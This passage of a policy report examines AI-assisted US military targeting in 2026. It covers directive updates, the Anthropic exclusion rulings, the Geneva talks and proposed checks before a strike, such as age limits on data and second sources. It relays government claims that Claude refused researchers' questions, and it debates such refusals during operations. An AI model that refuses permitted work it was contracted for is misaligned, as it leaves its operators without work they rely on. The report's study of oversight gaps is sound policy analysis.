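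On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, which made it due by 3 September. No replacement is known as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because the defence secretary must notify its defence committees within 30 days. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

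### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The revised targeting doctrine envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine's new chapter on the future also suggests that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter presents this as a forecast and does not order it. "Initiates actions" could mean anything from moving a drone to launching a missile. The approver would have better evidence if software sent a drone to take a new image, but could at most try to stop the strike if it launched the missile.

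The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for complying with the law. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

One passage suggests that AI could quickly compare target data from several platforms to corroborate it. That would be an independent check only if each platform had collected its own data. Some targeting experts hope that better-connected systems will also help in other ways, for example by automatically comparing a target with public websites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a comparison would have had a good chance of revealing the school at Minab.

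In response to the report, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This statement describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict the chapter, which is about the future. But it leaves open which decisions are critical. Choosing which of several thousand buildings to show an approver might not count as critical, although it largely determines what the approver can approve.

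In May a Pentagon official told CNN that, under the 2023 directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text, however, allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, provided they pass any required reviews.

### The June memorandum

Trump ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The public text does not require a person to approve a strike, but it requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition.

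The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but it does so in a paragraph about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. It also orders a classified annex, which might cover strike approval, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those tests could measure how often a system nominates the wrong building, although the memorandum doesn't specifically require that.

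The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US personnel depend. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as directed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had moved to exclude Anthropic for wanting such limits, though the memorandum doesn't name the company.

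### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances in later negotiations that the department would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a department order requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

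The disagreement over weapons covered only some uses of AI in targeting. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who said Claude and similar tools had flagged potential targets for commanders in Iran. Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons did not rule out this use if a person then approved each strike. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all the company's conditions, the approver of the Minab strike could still have received the same nomination with the same outdated label.

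The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. There is also a democratic argument that elected leaders and the military chain of command, not a company, should decide how the country uses lawful force.

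The concern about refusals is serious, but a contractual limit is a different problem from a sudden refusal. If a contract rules out autonomous weapons, the Pentagon knows beforehand and can buy a different product for them. A model that unexpectedly stops working is unreliable, and testing should try to expose that before anyone depends on it. The distinction is less clear if a company can decide midway through planning that an operation breaks its terms, because commanders may then have too little time to find a replacement.

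The public evidence can't settle Anthropic's argument about reliability, because the reported figures, such as a 10% error rate for Lavender and about 60% accuracy for Maven in recognising objects, don't measure how Claude would perform in an autonomous weapon. If tests showed that a system made fewer mistakes than human approvers, the company would need a different reason for insisting on human approval, such as accountability. If they showed that it made more, "all lawful purposes" would be a poor guide to which uses were wise.

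### Two rulings on the Anthropic ban

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. The table draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

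| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for the company's public statements | Because the company refused a contract term |
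| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | The other designation stands |

The courts reached different results partly because the laws are worded differently. The appeals court didn't dispute the California court's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the second law didn't require one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require one. The two courts' accounts of why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile, because both courts had essentially the same record.

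The majority in Washington also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could therefore influence its behaviour. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after deployment. The court did not consider the case of a supplier whose model refuses to endorse a target without evidence, but on this reasoning any supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks, including that one, might count as a risk.

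Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that by 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling. No result is known as of early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts. Neither court had to decide whether a person must approve each strike.

### Whether human approval is enough

Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The earlier cases support this view. An Israeli officer could approve a name from Lavender's list after listening for a man's voice, and the commander who approved the Minab strike may have had no sign that the evidence was old. Both approvals would satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

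Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Humans may well have made the decisions in the Minab strike. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on AI's role in the process. The duty to verify under Article 57 still applies to the states it binds, whatever software their staff use. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of the school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved.

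Supporters of faster targeting argue that the side that observes, decides and acts first has the advantage. A slow approval process could let an enemy move or fire its missiles, and some potential adversaries care less about civilian deaths. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. He said limits on gathering and analysing data had slowed operations in Afghanistan.

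These arguments are weaker when the target is a fixed building. Even at 1,000 strikes a day, reviews needn't be hasty, because their length depends on staffing as well as on the speed of the war. One approver on duty around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each target, while 20 on duty at all times and sharing the targets would have nearly 29 minutes for each. The drawback is that the larger group would probably include less senior officers.

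The Pentagon can also argue that commanders need discretion, because no single procedure suits every strike. Discretion lets a careful commander do more checking than a general rule would require. But discretion is much less useful if the software doesn't show which nominations are doubtful, because the commander then has no reason to treat one differently from another.

### What Congress has enacted

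US defence laws require reports to Congress about autonomous weapons, but no known provision requires a person to approve each conventional strike. The Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under a provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, it must also notify Congress within 30 days of waiving any requirement of Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last. A decision-support system outside the directive needs no waiver, so lawmakers might never hear about it this way.

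In 2026 a Senate panel approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today. The annual defence bill was still under negotiation in mid-November, and no new requirement for human approval is known to have become law by early December.

### Geneva: another two years

The international talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. After more than a decade of discussion, a group of government experts produced a final report for the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report contained "elements for an instrument" that states could use as a basis for negotiations. These elements are not binding, so governments can still argue over what human judgement and control should require.

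Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference decides by consensus, so a single country could have blocked the plan. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop" instead.

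Early on 21 November they gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and saying a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the opponents' consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

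Even a binding agreement might not cover the software behind the Gaza and Minab strikes. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) relays a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. With Lavender and Maven, people reportedly gave that order. The agreement could still affect such systems if it defined human control to include a real opportunity to verify the target, but the United States and Israel, whose forces use these systems, could each block that definition.

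## Proposed minimum checks before a strike, tested against the cases

People approved the strikes on the Belgrade embassy, the car in Kabul and the school in Minab, so a rule requiring only human approval would not have stopped them. More specific rules might have done better. Advocacy groups, officials and lawmakers have proposed some, and others are inferred from what went wrong.

### Five seconds for the decision

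In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, urged Congress to give members of the armed forces the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. The group proposes in its policy paper that a person should have at least five seconds to decide before such a weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the delay if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would exclude defensive systems that must act without delay.

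The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who look for traffic and lane markings. Working out whether a building is a school is a different task, so five seconds is at best enough time to press a stop button. The group says the window is necessary for oversight but does not guarantee it.

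Its best example is the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. After the first, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered them to ready status, apparently without realising that this would make the system fire automatically. A short delay with a clear warning might have let him stop it. (The paper also says the operator who shot down the Tornado had under ten seconds, which conflicts with the British inquiry's figure of about a minute.)

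The five-second minimum window would not apply to software that only recommends targets. Even if Congress extended it to cover them, an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender's list would be taking four times as long as required.

### Old data, hidden origins and unanswered doubts

US forces already had a weak age limit on target intelligence before Minab. According to Antena 3 CNN's Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, targets with old intelligence carried a warning, and staff needed a senior officer's approval to add them to the target list. Commanders waived the limit, and that failure suggests a stricter rule that would block approval until somebody had re-checked the site.

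Older entries are more likely to be wrong. If, hypothetically, 1% of military buildings were converted to civilian use each year, about 10 in 1,000 entries would be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten.

The limit has to run from the date someone last observed what the building was used for. A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports that staff reviewed the Minab site several more times after 2019 without updating the targeting database. If each review had reset the limit, the entry could have looked recent. Moving an entry to a new system shouldn't reset the limit either. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the old intelligence to two Pentagon databases, one of them an AI-powered platform meant to replace the other.

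The length of the age limit on images matters too. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a report that targeting officials used a satellite image about seven years old that did not show the school. A ten-year limit would have allowed that image. Commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted walls, so the officials' image may have been older than reported or less clear, or nobody may have recognised what it showed.

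A provenance rule would require showing the approver such dates, how staff located the target, and how many original observations support the claim. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for traceability in all military AI systems, and after Belgrade the CIA's director wanted nominations to state how analysts had found a building. Showing this information on the approver's screen would extend those proposals slightly.

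A second-source rule for ordinary strikes would require two observations that don't derive from each other, at least one of them about what the target is used for now. The rule is an inference from the Belgrade case and from the use of two sensors in nuclear warning.

The Air Force inspector general proposed an assigned challenger after Kabul, but only for urgent strikes in cities. Using one for planned strikes extends his idea. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows. He did not propose a rule, but a sensible one would suspend a nomination until somebody answered the concern in writing. Both the officer who doubted the Belgrade target and the analyst who noted changes at Minab in 2019 had information that a challenger with only the target folder would have lacked.

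### Testing before use and a pause after a disaster

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants AI systems to pass tests of robustness, explainability and other qualities before the Pentagon awards a contract. A *model card* would then list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and uses for which it was not certified. The group's example is Maven's image recognition, which developers initially trained on footage from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use in Ukraine until they added images from there.

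A line on the card such as "not certified to detect out-of-date records" would have contradicted what some Centcom staff reportedly believed about Maven, although no certificate could have shown an approver that the Minab entry was old. The card would be more useful if it also gave error rates for each kind of target, since an average can hide poor performance on homes or schools.

Congress has considered ways to collect such figures during use. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in the House bill for reporting and fixing AI incidents. A Senate committee's text would set up a repository that also covers near misses, according to Arms Control Today. If staff found a school on a target list the day before a strike, there might be no inquiry because nobody had died, but a record of the near miss would help estimate how many other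 nominations were wrong.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes a rule for what should happen after a disaster. If there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the rule would require temporarily suspending the AI system in comparable missions, independently reviewing the data and the approval process, and publicly explaining the system's role. He borrows the idea from software companies that, when a service fails too often, release no new features until engineers have fixed the cause. He also reports that the Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI systems when there are concerns about their reliability or legality.

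A pause could have affected most of the Iran campaign, because the school was hit on the first day and the strikes continued for 38 days. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. They could have suspended only the nominations of fixed sites with old data, rechecked them, and left the rest of the system running.

### The rules against four strikes

Each entry below is a judgement, rather than a finding, about whether the rule would have exposed the error before the weapon hit, assuming that staff followed it without a waiver.

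| Rule | Vincennes, 1988 | Belgrade, 1999 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second window | No: the captain had minutes | No: reviewers had weeks | No: the team had hours | No: too short to obtain a new image |
| Second source of different origin | Probably: the ship's display showed a climb | Probably: US officials had visited the embassy | Possibly: a local contact might have identified the aid office | Probably: the school had a website |
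| Age limit with a forced re-check | No: the data were seconds old | Possibly: a new image alone would not have identified the embassy | No: the video was live | Probably: recent images showed a school |
| Assigned challenger | Probably not: an officer suggested an airliner, with no effect | Probably: the obvious question was how anyone had found the building | Possibly: if the challenger could insist on identifying the office | Possibly: if there was time to examine this target |
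| Provenance shown to the approver | Probably not: the false altitude was a spoken report | Probably: the location was an estimate | Probably not: the team misread what it saw | Possibly: it would have shown the data's age, but not the school |
| Testing and disclosed error rates | No: the computer was right | No: the error was in a person's map work | No: people misread the video | Possibly: tests could have shown whether Maven flagged old entries |
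| Pause and audit | No: it starts too late | No: it starts too late | No: it starts too late | No: it starts too late |

The second-source rule does best, but its success depends on which source is used. In Belgrade, another military database would have repeated the embassy's old address. On the Vincennes, checking the display would have shown that the reported altitude was wrong, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the captain's decision.

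Kabul is the hardest case, and none of the rules is rated higher than "possibly" for it. The team had fresh video and several intelligence reports, so it could have claimed to meet most of these requirements. It needed to know who used one particular office, and a general rule might not have led anyone to ask.

The pause is worth more than the last row suggests, because it is meant to prevent the next error. Even so, an audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. The CIA's director blamed neglected databases for the Belgrade bombing, and 27 years later a neglected database entry led to the Minab strike. Hudson's rule would at least give commanders a reason to fix the fault, because they would want the system back.

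The table also leaves out the drawbacks of each rule. All four strikes went wrong, so they provide no evidence of how many valid attacks the same checks would have delayed.

### What the delay would cost

Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, gives a good example of the danger of waiting in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before US forces could strike them. A day spent looking for a second source would have let every launcher escape, and the next missile could have killed soldiers or civilians.

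*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that staff updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first. That was a reasonable use of scarce time, but it delayed updates to old records of fixed sites such as the school.

Suppose a force holds back strikes on 100 such sites for a day to re-check them. Three are now civilian, a mistaken strike on each would kill 40 people, and the re-check finds two of the three. The delay saves 80 lives, so it is worthwhile unless leaving the 97 real targets alone for that day would lead to more than 80 deaths. It might if a few of them are missile bases, so those should be checked first.

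The need for surprise is a harder objection to answer. An enemy may empty its headquarters after the first wave, so a postponed attack may hit an empty building. The best reply is that an attacker that chooses when the war starts can check its targets beforehand. Human Rights Watch makes a similar legal argument that an attacker can't use lack of time for checking as an excuse if its own choice of AI shortened that time.

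An enemy that skips these checks may still act faster. But if software cuts the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes, commanders can spend half an hour on a doubtful site and still finish sooner than before. Skipping tests can also slow a force down later. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has established where it fails, and then stop using it.

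Sometimes no second source exists, because an armed group may control the whole area or cloud may hide it, and poorer armies have fewer sensors. An absolute rule requiring two sources would prevent some lawful attacks and tempt staff to count a copy of the first source as a second. It would be better to let the approver proceed on one source if the evidence is strong, provided staff clearly record that there was only one and what else they tried to find. For a home or school, the lack of a second source is usually a reason to wait.

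### When waivers and reviews become routine

Minab is the strongest evidence that waivers can defeat a rule. A commander who can dismiss every warning at once can do so without reading any of them. Abolishing waivers would be dangerous, because a missile crew preparing to fire from a site with an old record is still a threat. The rule could instead require commanders to sign a separate waiver for each target, with a reason specific to that target, and to report the total number of waivers every day.

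Kane and Chaudhry put the Iran campaign at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 342 a day. If commanders waived the age limit for 5% of them, they would sign about 17 waivers a day, few enough to handle individually. At 50%, they would sign about 171, and anyone reading the daily total could see that waivers had become routine.

Reviews can also become a formality. Fecteau says people validated the Minab strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews. He worries that operators may confirm a model's logic instead of challenging it. Adding another signature would not help, but research on human checkers suggests that requiring reviewers to report a detail from the original source might.

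A force can also test its reviewers by planting false target nominations among the files they review. If they catch only six of 20, their approval is weak evidence that a target is valid, however complete the paperwork is. Exercises are safer for this test than a live target list, where somebody would have to remove the false nominations before they reached a unit that could fire.

An audit after a disaster carries the same risk. In a CNN follow-up carried by the US station KEYT, sources described the initial review of the Minab strike as "more surface-level". Investigators from outside the command that approved the strike would have less reason to stop at a surface-level review.

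### A graded rule

One fixed procedure would be too slow for a warship under attack and too weak for a strike on a house. The test set out at the start of the report, whether a check can prevent more harm than the delay would cause, suggests varying the procedure. More checking is warranted when the data are old, because an error is more likely; when the target is a home, because an error would do more harm; and when the target is a fixed site, because waiting does less harm.

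| Situation | Minimum check before approval | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming attack | Any check that takes seconds, within limits that staff tested beforehand | The crew may fire within those limits |
| Moving target, no attack under way | A fresh observation that could show the identification is wrong | The approver records why waiting is more dangerous |
| Fixed military site, recent data | Provenance on screen and a recent image | The site moves to a later wave |
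| Home, or any fixed site with old data | A new observation of its current use, a second source and a challenger | No strike, unless an attack from the site is imminent |

For an incoming attack, staff have to do the checks in advance. They would test the system against airliners, friendly aircraft with broken transponders and the weapons the enemy actually has, and narrow its settings if it failed. The five-second window could help with autonomous weapons that are not defending against an attack seconds away.

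Any cutoff for "recent" will be somewhat arbitrary, but thirty days would be a reasonable start for a country with its own imaging satellites. At the invented rate of 1% a year, fewer than one site in 1,000 would change use in that time.

A strike on a home needs two checks at different times. Analysts can confirm the target's identity days in advance, using evidence that doesn't come from the phone that led to his nomination. They have to wait until just before the strike to check whether he is at home and who else is there. If the target leaves while they check his identity, that is a real loss, though usually a small one if he is a junior militant.

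A graded rule encourages people to call everything urgent. The Kabul team sincerely believed that an attack was imminent, so the table's second row would have applied, and perhaps the first by the end. To limit this, the category should depend on what the target is doing, such as preparing to fire, not on how worried the approver is. The team would then have had to try at least once to identify the aid office during the hours the car was parked there.

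### Who would resist it

The Pentagon's leadership would probably object to these checks. Kane and Chaudhry describe a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and a policy of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. They think much of the earlier effort to remove barriers was overdue, but say the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity for evaluation to match. Commanders could also object that a written minimum would expose them to blame for a reasonable decision in an emergency. That concern is fair, but a recorded reason for waiting or not waiting would protect commanders who had taken care, as well as expose carelessness.

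Suppliers may not want to publish error rates that a competitor could use. An enemy could also use them to create the conditions in which a system fails. Classified model cards would address the security concern, as long as approvers and congressional committees could read them.

Human Rights Watch would probably find the graded rule too permissive. It wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have agreed on rules and safeguards. The case for a moratorium is stronger if forces ignore their own checks, as they reportedly did before Minab. But a moratorium would not have fixed the database entry, which staff choosing targets by hand could also have used.

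In Congress, the House Armed Services Committee's bill would bring mission planning and target selection under Directive 3000.09. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an analyst who called this a "big change". The Senate committee's bill would write the existing directive into law, as Senator Mark Kelly proposed. Neither change, as described, sets an age limit for intelligence or requires a second source. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly voted against the bill containing his own amendment because he objected to its $1.15 trillion cost, the administration's secrecy, and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.
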